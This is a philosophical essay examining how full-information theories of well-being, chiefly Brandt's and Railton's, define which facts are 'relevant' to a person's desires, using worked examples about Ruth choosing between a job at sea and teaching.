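Brandt's definitions also face a more serious threat of circularity. Cognitive psychotherapy confronts desires with *relevant* information, so if relevant information is whatever would change a desire during cognitive psychotherapy, each term is defined by the other. We can remove the circle by first describing the procedure without mentioning relevance. In this procedure, a person represents a piece of information, whatever it is, vividly, repeatedly and at suitable times, without outside influence. A fact is relevant to a desire if representing it in this way would change the desire. Cognitive psychotherapy is then the same procedure applied to all the available facts that are relevant in this sense.

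The definition also doesn't settle in advance which desires survive. In a 1972 paper, Brandt wrote of bringing to mind all the knowable facts "that would tend either to weaken or to strengthen the desire" (quoted in Shope 1978, *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*). A desire can weaken without disappearing, or grow stronger, after a person considers many relevant facts.

Piper's remaining charge is that the test is weak, which she explains by comparing it with Mill's. Mill's informed judges might make a pleasure higher by choosing it, or they might choose it because their experience lets them recognize that it is already higher. Piper calls the first reading democratic and the second elite. Mill took the elite reading of his test, while Brandt took the democratic reading of his, on which any desire that survives is rational, whatever the reason it survives. On the elite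 reading, Piper explains, a desire survives only because the person, with the help of the facts, independently recognizes that it is rational. The drinker's craving could then fail the test even if he never stopped feeling it. But this reading needs a standard of rationality that doesn't come from the test, and Brandt designed the test to avoid having to supply one. Criteria of relevance that don't rest on causal effects need such a standard too.

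### Changes that are not corrections

The criterion also counts too many facts as relevant. Brandt noticed one form of this problem himself. In a passage that Piper quotes, he asks how many desires would be irrational if it were enough that they could *conceivably* weaken when the person kept reminding herself of the difference between what she has learned to like and what originally pleased her. Almost every learned desire would fail this test, and his list includes a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother, and even the desire for one's own happiness.

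He therefore counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper replies that this draws no distinction, because "would" already refers to an imagined situation and "actually" adds nothing. That seems wrong, because we can conceive of an unlit match lighting if struck whether it is wet or dry, but only a dry one would light.

Brandt's answer works, but it makes the rationality of affection for one's mother depend on a psychological accident. If Ruth's affection would fade once she reminded herself often enough that it began with warmth and milk, Brandt must call it irrational, at least to that extent. Shope's comparison with belief suggests why this is too hasty. A belief that starts in prejudice can become rational by later acquiring good evidence, and Shope complains that Brandt overlooks the same possibility for desires. Ruth's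 affection may now rest on thirty years of her mother's company, even if it began with milk.

Curiosity shows the difficulty more clearly. Someone halfway through a detective novel very much wants to know who the murderer is, just to know. The answer is on the last page, so the evidence is publicly accessible, and vividly representing it would end her desire at once. Taken literally, the test implies that her curiosity is irrational, and so is nearly everyone's curiosity about anything already known. The information surely satisfies her desire rather than discrediting it, but a criterion based only on whether the desire disappears can't make that distinction. Brandt would have to add an exception for desires that disappear because the person has got what she wanted.

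Allan Gibbard, whom Shemmer lists among the critics of full-information accounts, gives two harder cases. In the first, someone enjoys company at dinner but would lose that taste if he thought vividly about what digestion involves, with everyone at the table chewing and swallowing. In the second, an honest official would become corrupt if he dwelt on what bribes could buy. The information in both cases is true and available, and it would change what the person wants, so the causal criterion counts it as relevant. The criterion therefore implies that the taste for company is irrational, and that the official's attachment to honesty is too if he would lose it completely.

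Neither man seems to have learned that he was wrong. The diner already knew that people digest their food, and the official already knew that money buys things. They didn't dwell on these facts, and for the official, that may be part of being honest.

In discussing therapy, Sennett observes that drugs and conditioning can also change desires. A chemist could argue from this that desires are essentially brain states, only accidentally linked to information. We don't say this about beliefs, because drugs change a belief only by disrupting the process by which people normally form beliefs, whereas evidence changes it through that process. Brandt would need a similar account of desire to show that when a fact changes a desire, it corrects the desire rather than just removing it, as a drug might. Learning theory can't provide this account, because conditioning explains the diner's disgust as well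 as it explains the cure of the condensed-milk addict.

### Effects that depend on content

Brandt restricts which effects count. According to Velleman, Brandt's rule requires that the information affect only particular desires and that the effect come from the information's content.

The restriction handles one kind of interference well. Suppose Ruth recites the kings of England, with dates, every time she thinks about going to sea. After a month she may find that the sea bores her. Everything she recited was true and public, but its content had nothing to do with the effect. A list of popes would have had the same effect, so her desire for the sea hasn't failed any test. News that depressed her so much that she stopped wanting anything wouldn't count either, because its effect wouldn't be confined to particular desires.

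The diner's case is harder to classify. In one sense his reaction depends on content, because thoughts about digestion disgust him and thoughts about kings would not. If Brandt requires only this, the facts about digestion are relevant and the diner's taste for company fails Brandt's test.

One could apply the restriction more strictly by swapping the facts for something equally unpleasant on another subject. If picturing a blocked drain whenever he thought of his friends would put the diner off just as much, then disgust put him off, rather than anything he learned about dinner. But used carelessly, the stricter test would also exclude facts that ought to count. Suppose Ruth's desire to sail has a strength of 8 on some scale. It falls to 3 after she pictures the deafness described in the hearing records, but only to 6 after she pictures a stranger's deafness in equal detail. Fear alone therefore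 accounts for 2 points of the drop, and a careful theorist would count only the other 3, which come from learning that the deafness is likely to be *hers*.

Subtracting in this way probably solves the diner's case, but it doesn't solve the official's. The content of the information tempts him, namely that this bribe would buy him a villa. The thought of a stranger's equally pleasant villa wouldn't tempt him to take a bribe. The effect is also specific, since it changes his desire for the money and his attachment to honesty but not his taste in music.

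Sobel's emphasis on an accurate idea of each option gives the same results. Someone at dinner with friends doesn't normally notice anybody's digestion, so dwelling on it gives him a less accurate idea of the evening. The official does get a more accurate idea of life in the villa.

Brandt could reply in two ways. The first is to say that the official has dwelt on only some of the relevant facts, and should also picture the trial, his children's faces if they found out, and the people who paid for the villa. Picturing these might restore his honesty, but it might not. Suppose a contractor adds the 50,000-pound bribe to his bill and the city recovers it from 500,000 taxpayers. Each of them loses 10 pence, which won't move the official however vividly he pictures it.

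The second reply accepts the result. If the official would want the bribe after facing every relevant fact, perhaps it would be good for him, and the objection to taking it is moral. Railton says something similar about people with cruel desires. This position is defensible as a claim about well-being, but it is harder for Brandt to hold, because he proposed that talk of rational desire should replace talk of the good in general. It also leaves out the fact that the official cares about being honest for its own sake, and the procedure ends this concern without revealing any mistake in it.

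### Facts that matter only together

So far the criterion applies to facts one at a time. In Velleman's summary of Brandt, the person represents "every item of such information" that would affect his desires, which raises the question of what counts as an item.

Suppose Ruth wants to be at sea for its own sake, with a strength of 6. She has never been aware of two facts about her childhood. Fact *f* is that as a small child she went to the harbour only on Fridays. Fact *g* is that her father, whom she adored, was home only on Fridays. Neither fact alone would affect her much. But if she had both in mind, she would see that the harbour days were the days with her father, and her love of ships would begin to look to her like love of him.

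| Facts Ruth has in mind | Strength of her desire for the sea |
|---|---|
| neither | 6 |
| *f* alone | 6 |
| *g* alone | 6 |
| *f* and *g* | 2 |

If we test the facts separately, both are irrelevant. A procedure that showed Ruth only the relevant facts would therefore omit both and leave her desire at full strength, whereas showing her everything would reduce it to 2.

The table shows that several facts can together greatly change what a person wants, even if none of them would change it alone. The causal criterion leaves out each of these facts as irrelevant, so an informed self with only the "relevant" information can want something different from one with "full" information. The criterion therefore doesn't remove the difference between the two, although it had seemed to.

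Brandt could answer that "Ruth went to the harbour only on Fridays, and her father was home only on Fridays" is a single proposition that the evidence supports and that would change her desire. That is true, but testing it amounts to testing the two facts as a set. So we can call a *set* of facts relevant if having all of them in mind would change the desire.

This includes too much. Let *h* be the fact that the harbour railings were green, and suppose that it never makes any difference to what Ruth wants, whatever else she knows. The set of *f*, *g* and *h* still lowers her desire to 2, so the set is relevant even though *h* contributes nothing to the change. The same argument works for any other such fact, so every fact that makes no difference to what she wants belongs to some relevant set.

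The usual fix is to require the set to be minimal, meaning that it changes the desire and no smaller part of it does. The set of *f* and *g* is minimal, because each fact alone leaves the desire at 6. Adding *h* gives a set that is not minimal, because *f* and *g* change the desire without it. We can then call a fact relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set.

Minimality removes the idle facts, but it can also remove one that matters. Let *m* be the fact that Ruth was wild about the sea on holidays before her father took the job that kept him away. Alone, *m* leaves her desire at 6. Added to *f* and *g*, it brings the desire back from 2 to 6, since it suggests that her love of the sea came first. No set containing *m* is minimal, because neither the set of all three facts nor any smaller set containing *m* changes her desire. If Ruth considers only the facts that belong to minimal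 sets, she ends at 2, whereas she would be at 6 if she considered all the facts or none of them.

We can handle all four facts by defining a fact as relevant if adding it to some set of other facts would change the desire. Adding *f* to *g* lowers the desire from 6 to 2, and so does adding *g* to *f*. Adding *m* to both raises it from 2 to 6. Adding *h* never changes it. Relevance still depends on sets, because whether adding a fact changes the desire depends on which other facts accompany it.

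This definition is hard to apply. Each fact can be in or out of a set, so 40 facts have 2^40 subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone who could find out the effect of one subset every second would need nearly 35,000 years to test them all. To show that the railings are irrelevant, she would have to compare Ruth's desire with and without *h* for every combination of the other 39 facts, which makes about 550 billion comparisons. If facts interacted only in pairs, she could test all 780 pairs in 13 minutes, but *m* makes a difference only in combination with two other facts, and some facts could need ten.

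These numbers don't make the definition false, because there can be a truth about which facts are relevant to Ruth's desire even if nobody could work it out, just as there is a truth about how many fish are in the sea. But they do undermine the hope, encouraged by the word "relevant", that a theorist could first pick out a short list of facts and then ask what an ordinary person would want if she knew them. Unless some law of psychology rules out large interactions between facts, we can rely on the short list only if we already know how the full list would affect her desire. Giving Ruth all 40 facts at once would avoid the search, but the same approach would also give the diner his thoughts about digestion.

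## Can relevance be defined without already knowing what is valuable?

Thoughts about digestion are relevant under the causal criterion because they can end a man's taste for company. But most people would say that they have nothing to do with whether dinner with his friends would be good for him. The hearing records, by contrast, have a great deal to do with whether the voyage would be good for Ruth. One could therefore call information relevant if it bears on what is good for the person.

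A full-information theorist can't use that definition, because he explains what is good for Ruth as what she would want, or want herself to want, if she had the relevant information. He would have to know what is good for her before he could decide which facts to give her informed self, and her informed self would then have nothing left to settle. Suppose one theorist thinks deafness would be bad for Ruth and gives her informed self the hearing records. Another thinks only adventure makes a life go well and leaves them out. The two informed selves may well want different things, and each theorist will then find his own opinion confirmed.

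Alternatively, he can pick out the facts without mentioning her good, as Brandt did. He then needs a reason for picking those facts. A rule that the informed self knows whatever appears in Ruth's local newspaper would be clear and mention no values, but nobody would suppose that reading the paper gives her wishes special standing. The easiest way to defend a better rule is to say that it tends to give the right verdicts about what is good for people, but that defence relies on the verdicts the theory was meant to explain. An acceptable definition would therefore have to describe the relevant facts without mentioning what is valuable, and its justification couldn't depend on the verdicts it gives.

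### Information that improves a choice

Decision theorists measure the worth of information by how much it is expected to improve a choice. Suppose the teaching post is worth 5 to Ruth. The job at sea is worth 10 if the ship takes the southern route and 0 if it takes the northern one, and she puts the chance of the southern route at 0.4. The 5, 10 and 0 represent how strongly she wants each outcome, and we hold them fixed.

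If she has to choose without knowing the route, going to sea has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she should teach, which is worth 5. Suppose instead that she can call the shipping company and learn the route before she decides. With probability 0.4 it is the southern route, and she will go to sea, for 10. With probability 0.6 it is the northern route, and she will teach, for 5. Her expected value before she calls is therefore 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. That is 2 more than she would get without calling, so the information is worth 2 to her.

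A less reliable source is worth less. Suppose she can ask only a clerk, who is right 80 per cent of the time whichever route the ship takes. He will name the southern route with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If he does, the chance that he is right is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.727, and going to sea has an expected value of about 7.27. If he names the northern route, she should teach. Her expected value if she asks him is 0.44 × 7.27 + 0.56 × 5, or about 6, so the clerk's opinion is worth about 1.

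If he is right only 58 per cent of the time, his naming the southern route raises its probability to about 0.48, and the sea is still worth only 4.8. Ruth would teach whichever route he named, so his opinion is worth nothing to her, even though it is evidence about the route. But if a second, independent clerk of the same quality also named the southern route, its probability would rise to 0.56 and she should sail. As with the two facts about her childhood Fridays, information that makes no difference alone can matter in combination.

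In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind: in Leonard Savage's decision theory, a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931, and so had Ramsey, in a short note published long after his death (Ramsey 1990, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*).

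To sketch the proof, let P(e) be the probability of each possible answer e, and V(a, e) the expected value of act a given that answer. Someone who must act without an answer can expect at most the value of the best single act, max Σ P(e)V(a, e). Someone who hears the answer first can choose the best act for each answer, and expects Σ P(e) max V(a, e). The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because she can still do what she would have done without the answer. It is larger if some answer she might get would make a different act better. In Ruth's case the two quantities are 5 and 7.

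This suggests defining information as relevant to a choice if it could improve the choice, given what the person already prefers. The definition takes her preferences as given, and she already accepts the reason for using it, since she wants to get what she prefers. It also gives sensible results where the causal criterion does not. The diner learns nothing from dwelling on digestion about which evening would best satisfy his preferences. The official who would be corrupted by thinking about villas learns nothing from it about how to satisfy his current preferences, which rank honesty above money.

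The theorem has conditions, though. The evidence must be free, meaning that the agent minds nothing about getting it. The last page of a detective novel isn't free for a reader who would rather be kept guessing. Getting the evidence must also not affect the events on which the outcomes depend, and the agent must have precise beliefs and desires. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result doesn't extend to agents who lack them, on the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. This matters here because many people's desires are imprecise. Ruth might want the southern route more than the teaching post without there being any fact about whether she wants it twice as much.

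But even if Ruth's desires are perfectly precise, the calculation can't determine which intrinsic desires she should have. Suppose she already knows that the ship will take the southern route, so that the sea is worth 10 to her and teaching 5. She then watches a long and truthful film about life on board. Her desire to be at sea for its own sake drops to 3, and she takes the teaching post. By her earlier desires, the film left her 5 worse off, because she gave up something worth 10 for something worth 5. Without the film she would have gone to sea, which is worth only 3 by her later desires, so by those desires it left her 2 better off. Both sums are correct. To know which one measures what the film did for her, we need to know which numbers measure her good, and that is what a full-information account is supposed to establish.

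A decision theorist might reply that the 10 was only an estimate of how much Ruth would enjoy the sea, which she didn't know until she saw the film. That is right if enjoyment is all she wants from the sea, since the sea is then a means to enjoyment and the calculation applies as before. But if she wants to be at sea even on days when she is cold and bored, the 10 would have to be an estimate of how much the sea is really worth to her. A subjectivist can identify that worth only with how much she would want the sea if she had the relevant information.

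### Keeping the ends and correcting the means

One response is to accept this limit and let information correct only the means. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin 1991) defends this position for reasons to act. Hubin calls a desire basic if it is not motivated by another of the person's desires together with her beliefs. On his view, a person's reasons to act depend on her own basic desires combined with *corrected* beliefs. Suppose a friend who wants only to make money on the stock market asks for advice. She thinks Megamotors shares are a good investment, but her adviser knows they are about to crash. It would be perverse to tell her to buy them because of her mistaken belief.

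Brandt would say that her desire for the shares is irrational because it wouldn't survive the facts. Hubin agrees that it wouldn't, but he thinks buying the shares is a mistake because they won't make her money and she wanted them only for the money, not because her desire wouldn't survive. For him, what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it would. Your desire to spend your life with someone might not survive learning every thought that person has ever had, but Hubin sees no reason to leave them if you know you will never learn all those thoughts.

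Hubin gives another example in *Desires, Whims and Values*. Someone loves the taste of tripe but would be so disgusted by a vivid awareness of where it comes from that she would never want to eat it again, whatever it tasted like. She has no principled objection to eating an animal's stomach lining and is merely squeamish. Hubin calls the aversion she would gain a "counterfeit" and the desire she would lose a "truant", because that desire would be missing from the idealized list even though it still gives her a reason to eat tripe.

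"Should" has a clear meaning when we apply it to the Megamotors shares, because we can compare them with the money they were meant to make. A basic desire doesn't serve any further desire, so to say that it should not survive the facts, we would need a standard of what is worth wanting. That would bring back the circularity the theorist was trying to avoid. Hubin concludes that facts can't discredit a basic desire at all, though having it may get in the way of other desires. On his approach, relevant information is whatever shows which actions would satisfy the person's basic desires.

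Hubin also denies that hypothetical desires give anyone new reasons. Suppose Brandt's procedure would teach a woman that skydiving is a pleasure, and she would then want to do it. She already has a reason to skydive, because she wants pleasure. To test this, Hubin imagines someone who knows that an act would bring about something she wants, with no drawbacks, but whose brain has a quirk that would keep the facts from making her want to do it. She seems to have just as good a reason to do it as anyone else, so the reason doesn't come from the hypothetical desire.

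Murphy (1999) similarly proposes that desire theories of well-being drop the appeal to ideal information. The usual objection is that people's actual desires are too often bad guides. Heathwood, who calls this the problem of defective desires, notes that many writers consider it decisive and that Robert Adams thought it the theory's "gravest disadvantage".

Hubin has two ways of making the problem less serious. He suggests that a person has reason to satisfy only those desires that don't conflict with her values, meaning the concerns that define who she is and what her life is about. This handles the case of the drinker who wants to see his daughter grow up. If his craving conflicts with his values, it gives him no reason to drink, whether or not pictures of liver failure would weaken it.

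The other concerns desires that people describe incompletely. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", Mr White wishes his dead son alive again, and what comes to the door is apparently a mangled, reanimated corpse. Hubin remarks that Mr White gets what he wished for but not what he wanted. The same may be true of Ruth. If she has pictured open decks and new ports, and the job is mostly night watches, she may never have wanted *that* job. Her disappointment would then be a sign of what she had wanted all along, and we wouldn't need to consult an imaginary Ruth with new desires.

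This makes the view more plausible, but it also brings back some of the difficulty it was meant to remove. Accurate information would make both Ruth and the tripe eater recoil. Hubin has to say that the tripe eater did want tripe and that her disgust would only change her, whereas Ruth's reaction may show that she never wanted this kind of life. He admits that it is hard to say exactly what states like wanting consist in. Until someone does, we can't always tell whether a fact reveals what a person wanted or merely destroys the desire. The theorist needed a criterion of relevance to draw much the same distinction.

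### What the option is like

Sobel wants information to correct intrinsic desires too. He counts a fact as relevant if it helps give a person an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. Because he offers this test as a reply to Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005), his reason for it matters as much as the test.

Enoch presents subjectivists with a dilemma. He thinks they have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, because they want a person's good to engage her as she is, but that actual desires give hopeless verdicts. Informed desires give better verdicts, yet improving a desire seems to make sense only if the desire tracks something independent of it, as a watch with fresh batteries tracks the time. Enoch argues that better verdicts can't justify the improvement, because many possible theories would agree with our verdicts and we would need a further reason to accept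 one of them. Lewis appeals to our habit of imagining an option more fully, but Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are finding out about values that don't depend on their desires.

He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel observes that this is a large exception, since Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all wrote in that spirit. Sobel also finds it hard to believe that subjectivists chose full information to get answers they had already settled on. Critics of the theory often complain that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want, and someone rigging a test would surely pick one with more predictable results.

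Sobel's positive argument extends the lesson of the ice-cream tasting to desires in general. The tasting was a search for existing facts, but only about how the flavours taste. A woman who longs to marry a sweetheart she wrongly believes compatible with her wants a marriage that she has falsely imagined and cannot have. If getting something benefits a person because she wants it, then that thing must be what she actually wants. Sobel concludes that the demand for accuracy comes from subjectivism itself.

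This test seems to be just what the theorist needed. It doesn't mention value, and the reason for using it doesn't depend on whether its verdicts are right.

The reason fits some corrections better than others. It explains why information may cancel a desire, because a desire can be directed at something that doesn't exist. It fits less well when information creates a desire, because someone who has never wanted pineapple has no misdirected desire to correct. Sobel says that a desire is truly for an option when accurate information sustains *or creates* it. But when he defends new desires, he mostly appeals to a different idea, that a good need not feel alien to me just because I didn't know I would like it. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to avoid asking for fear of acquiring a stranger's desires. He uses the same idea against Enoch, arguing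 that deferring to all of a person's actual desires means including the ones she disowns, which is a poor way to ensure that her good isn't alien to her.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey has complained that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles can be. Removing a misdirected desire does seem different from supplying a missing one, and an argument for the first isn't automatically an argument for the second.

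In the restaurant and ice cream examples, though, the information may only have told people how to get what they already wanted. The visitors wanted a good meal before they asked, and the taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy. Sobel raises this point himself and replies that Enoch can't use it, because Enoch also asks theorists like Hubin why some actual desires should count and others not. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but Hubin can use the point, and neither example shows that information ever corrects a basic desire. Enoch later defended his objection in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

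The test also has to separate the digestion facts from the pleasures of dinner. It does this easily if "what the dinner would be like" means what it would be like to be there, because the diner wouldn't notice anyone's digestion. It also excludes the origin of tripe, because the eater can't taste where it came from.

But this reading also leaves out facts that seem to matter a great deal. Suppose the crew despise Ruth but hide it so well that she never suspects. Her voyage would feel exactly like a voyage among friends. If only how the voyage feels counts, her informed self doesn't need to know about their contempt, and she could go on wanting a friendship that isn't there. This repeats the sweetheart's mistake, which Sobel plainly means to avoid, because he asks for an accurate understanding of the option "phenomenological and otherwise".

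If we include the "otherwise", the crew's contempt counts as a fact about what the voyage is like. Unfortunately, the guests' digestion equally counts as a fact about the dinner. The person would feel neither, but either could change what he or she wants.

Asking whether the information corrects a false belief separates these two cases but doesn't work for others. Ruth would wrongly believe that the crew liked her, whereas the diner has no false beliefs about dinner. But suppose the diner thinks that tripe is a kind of pasta. Telling her the truth corrects a false belief, and if she then loses the desire out of squeamishness, the test implies that she never really wanted tripe. Yet she cared only about the taste, which hasn't changed. The test also wouldn't help with the pineapple case, where the man has no false belief and just doesn't know how pineapple tastes.

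A vegetarian might enjoy a soup without knowing that it contains beef stock. She can't taste what is wrong with it either, but it seems right to say that she doesn't want *this* soup, because she, unlike the tripe eater, already objects to eating animals. Ruth, similarly, already cares whether the people she takes for friends are really her friends.

This suggests a more workable test, on which relevant information includes everything about how the option would feel to the person, and any facts she wouldn't feel that bear on something she already cares about. The beef stock and the crew's contempt are then relevant, but the facts about digestion and the origin of the tripe are not. One can apply this test without first knowing what is good for anyone, and Sobel's argument still supports it, since a vegetarian who wants the soup wants it as she falsely believes it to be.

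The drawback is that the test now relies on Hubin's restriction for everything outside the person's experience. Suppose Ruth had never cared whether friendliness was sincere, and would begin to care only when she learned the truth about the crew. The revised test would leave that truth out, and her informed self would be content with the pretence. Some subjectivists will accept this because they think a person who doesn't care about sincerity loses nothing when it is missing. Anyone who thinks Ruth would be learning something about her own good needs a reason to treat her new concern as a discovery, when the diner's disgust at digestion was only a reaction.

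### Including everything

A theorist can give the informed self every fact instead of selecting the relevant ones. This is the natural reading of Railton's word "full", and it seems to avoid the dilemma, because a theory that includes every fact doesn't need to define relevance. As Loeb notes, nobody reasonably expects to be fully informed, but we can still ask what a fully informed person would be motivated to do.

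Sobel sketches a Humean argument for including all information. We use reason to find out what is true, but desires can't be true or false. Desires formed with complete and accurate information are therefore influenced by reason as much as desires can be, so preferring them isn't arbitrary. He sets this argument aside because it doesn't seem to be what subjectivists had in mind. Neither Williams nor Lewis required knowledge of all truths, presumably because a person can understand an option without it. Sobel also mentions an objection from Hallvard Lillehammer, who thinks that such an argument already relies on the normative notion of being more rational.

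Even if we allow that notion, and knowing more truths makes Ruth a better-informed believer, it doesn't follow that reason produces every change these truths cause in her desires. Hubin gives an extreme example, in which a vivid awareness of all the facts puts someone's brain into an electrochemical state that fills her with bizarre desires or leaves her unable to want anything. Her information would be complete and accurate, but we could learn nothing from her desires about what she has reason to do. Brandt's requirement that effects come from the content of the information would exclude this case, but not the official's temptation.

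Railton's use of an adviser reduces this problem. The diner's informed self may have lost all taste for company, but he knows that the actual diner won't be thinking about digestion and would have a pleasant evening, so he can want his actual self to go. An adviser who had read a lover's every thought could likewise want the actual couple to stay together.

The official's case is harder. If dwelling on villas has ended his informed self's concern for honesty, that self, as his adviser, will probably want the actual official to want the bribe. The adviser can discount changes in his own tastes, because he is planning for someone whose tastes haven't changed, but he can't discount changes in what he cares about on that person's behalf, because those concerns are the basis of his planning.

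Good's theorem compares choices by one fixed set of preferences. The official's preferences have changed, so the theorem does not support giving him more facts, although the slogan that free information never hurts may suggest that it does.

The theorist also still has to select information, because he must keep evaluative facts from the informed self. And he loses a way of checking his verdicts, since any fact might have changed them and only a mind that could take in every fact could find out. A criterion of relevance would let us say that Ruth's informed self would stay ashore because of the solvent, and let us ignore the drownings on other ships.

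### David and the music festival

Zhuang argues that Railton's account can't escape circularity or something just as bad. The example is David, the traveller who doesn't know about the nearby music festival. Zhuang assumes that music would be good for David in itself, and asks how we could know that a fully informed David would want his actual self to go. Zhuang considers three answers and rejects them all.

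We may have no way of knowing what the informed David would want. He has only descriptive information, and people differ in what is intrinsically good for them, so apparently only someone who already knew that music was good for David could tell. Zhuang infers that the account rests on unexplained personal desires, and in the end on what David thinks is good for him, which makes it circular.

If we do know, it may be because of what David wants now. But that makes his good depend on his current state of mind, and it overlooks people who have never heard music and would love it. Or it may be because full information would turn him into a music lover, but that gives the actual David no reason to go. Zhuang adds that becoming one wouldn't even prove that music was good for him, because some fans care only about the atmosphere at concerts.

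The charge of circularity fails. Whether a key fits a lock depends only on their shapes, even if nobody has tried it. Similarly, it can be a psychological fact that David would want to hear music, even if we could never find it out. Zhuang anticipates this kind of reply and objects that it leaves David's desires unexplained, but a theory of what is good for people doesn't have to explain why they have the desires they have. The theory would be circular only if the informed David wanted to hear music *because* he judged that hearing it was good for him, and someone can want to hear music without judging that.

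Zhuang is more persuasive about how theorists use their examples. Zhuang thinks the only reason it seems obvious that Lonnie's informed self would choose clear liquids is that we share Lonnie's interest in health. Zhuang also thinks the account itself gives us no method for working out what that self would choose. Similarly, a theorist who finds it obvious that Ruth's hearing matters and the colour of the ship's funnel doesn't may be consulting his own values. That would make him an unreliable judge of what she would want, but it wouldn't make the definition circular.

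The objection about David's present state of mind confuses independence from his opinions with independence from his mind. As Zhuang describes Railton's requirement, the facts that make something good for David must not depend on anyone's opinions. David's capacity to enjoy music is a fact about his mind, but it doesn't depend on his opinions, and he could be wrong about it. Since Railton counts such capacities among the relevant facts, his account also covers people who have never heard music.

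The most serious of the three objections is that David would have no reason to go to the festival. How strong it is depends on how he would come to love music. If an evening at the festival would be enough, he is like the visitor who takes a local's advice about restaurants, and it is hard to see why the pleasure should count as somebody else's good. But suppose he would love music only after learning everything about harmony and its history, and would be bored by the festival without that knowledge. Railton's adviser would know this too, and because his wishes are for David as he actually is, he need not want David to go.

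But he might want David to spend five years studying harmony, so that David too would come to love music. If David has no present wish that the studying would serve, Hubin's approach gives him no reason to begin. Railton could say that it would be good for David because he has the capacity to become such a listener. But David presumably has the capacity to become many other things, including a man who can't bear company at dinner. To explain why only the first change would benefit him, Railton needs to distinguish facts that show David what he could enjoy from facts that merely turn him into someone who enjoys different things, and requiring "full" information doesn't do that.

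## Do the order and manner of presenting facts change the result?

A theorist who has settled which facts Ruth's informed self should have must still say how she receives them, because a person takes in each fact in some particular form, and usually one fact before another. He can ignore this only if form and order make no difference to what she ends up wanting. Hu, Pessiglione and colleagues (2019) point out in *Order matters* that standard theories of decision assume they make no difference to ordinary choices. On those theories, a person reads values off a stable utility function, so how she acquired her information shouldn't matter.

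### One fact in many forms

Velleman (1988) argues that Brandt's theory fails on this point because the same facts can be represented in different ways, and different representations can move the same person differently. Brandt asks for an "ideally vivid" representation, but vividness does not single out one of them. So the facts may have no single effect on a person's desires, in which case Brandt's test has no definite result.

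Suppose the hearing records show that 10 of every 40 sailors on Ruth's line go deaf by the age of fifty. She could read that a quarter of them go deaf, or that three quarters don't. She could look at a chart, or listen to a recording of a conversation as a deaf sailor hears it. She could watch a film of a deaf sailor unable to follow the speeches at his daughter's wedding, or of another happily repairing a boat. All of these are accurate, but they probably wouldn't all affect her wish to go to sea in the same way.

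Brandt could reply that the films contain facts that the chart leaves out, so Ruth should see all of them. This is a good answer for the two films, which are about different men, but not for the sentences "a quarter go deaf" and "three quarters don't", because anyone who knows one can work out the other by subtraction. If the two sentences affect Ruth differently, the difference comes from the wording.

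It's hard to say whether vividness could decide between them, because it isn't clear what vividness is. It can't be only the amount of detail, since an accurate image of a night watch might contain little except black water. Langkau, in *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, distinguishes vivid mental images from vivid imaginative experiences. Ruth might picture the ship sharply and feel nothing, or have only a blurred picture of it and feel very homesick. *Vividness as the Similarity Between Generated Imagery and an Internal Model* lists the definition of vividness among the core questions that decades of research on visual imagery have left open. It proposes that an image is more vivid the closer it comes to a model the person already has. If Ruth's model of a ship comes from adventure novels, her image of the cabin could then be extremely vivid and quite wrong.

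Requiring accuracy as well would not decide between the two sentences about deafness, since both are accurate. Choosing whichever representation has the strongest effect doesn't help either. The recording might have the strongest effect against going to sea, and a film of a landfall at dawn the strongest effect in favour, so the theorist would still have to say how the two combine. He also can't choose the representation that would give Ruth the right desire, since he was supposed to use the test to find out which desire that is.

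Piper objects in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that cognitive psychotherapy is a kind of conditioning, not reasoning. This helps explain why the way facts are presented matters so much here. A conclusion follows from its premises however they are presented, but conditioning works through the stimulus itself, so a different stimulus may well have a different result even if it carries the same information.

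### Which fact comes first

Loeb argues more broadly, against all theories of this kind, that someone with full information could still be motivated in any of several ways. The order in which she learns the facts may be one reason, because a fact she learns first can change how she receives later ones.

When the order of the facts changes what someone believes, this seems to be a mistake that good reasoning would remove. Suppose Ruth starts out thinking the ship's officers are equally likely to be kind or unkind. She then reads letters praising them, which are three times as likely if the officers are kind, and a complaint, which is twice as likely if they are unkind. Assume that each piece of evidence has this force whether or not she has seen the other. The letters multiply the odds of kindness by 3 and the complaint multiplies them by 1/2. The order of multiplication makes no difference,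 so she should end with odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 per cent, whichever she reads first. If the letters make her dismiss the complaint just because she read them first, she has reasoned badly.

No such rule applies to intrinsic desires. Suppose Ruth has to take in two facts: the crew spend every evening together and are hardly ever alone, and the teacher she would replace spends most evenings by himself, reading. She has never thought much about whether she prefers company or solitude. If she imagines either life fully, she begins to acquire a taste for what it offers, and once she has that taste, it is harder to change.

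Let *c* measure how much she likes company for its own sake, with negative values meaning that she likes solitude. It starts at 0. Her desire for the sea has a strength of 5 + *c*, and her desire to teach has a strength of 5 − *c*. The first fact she takes in moves *c* by 2 in its own direction, and the second moves it back by 1.

| Order | *c* after the first fact | *c* after both | Desire for the sea | Desire to teach |
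|---|---|---|---|---|
| crew, then teacher | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| teacher, then crew | −2 | −1 | 4 | 6 |

Ruth ends up with the same two facts and the same beliefs in both cases, but she prefers the sea if she started with the crew and teaching if she started with the teacher. She has acquired a taste, as people commonly do, from whichever she happened to meet first. It is hard to find a mistake in either case, since she hasn't exaggerated how sociable the crew are or forgotten about the teacher.

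Ordinary repetition might remove the effect. Brandt requires the person to represent the facts repeatedly, and after going back and forth a hundred times, Ruth might settle at the same value of *c* from either starting point. Or she might become more and more fixed in whichever taste she formed first. Which of these would happen depends on her psychology and can't be inferred from her having full information.

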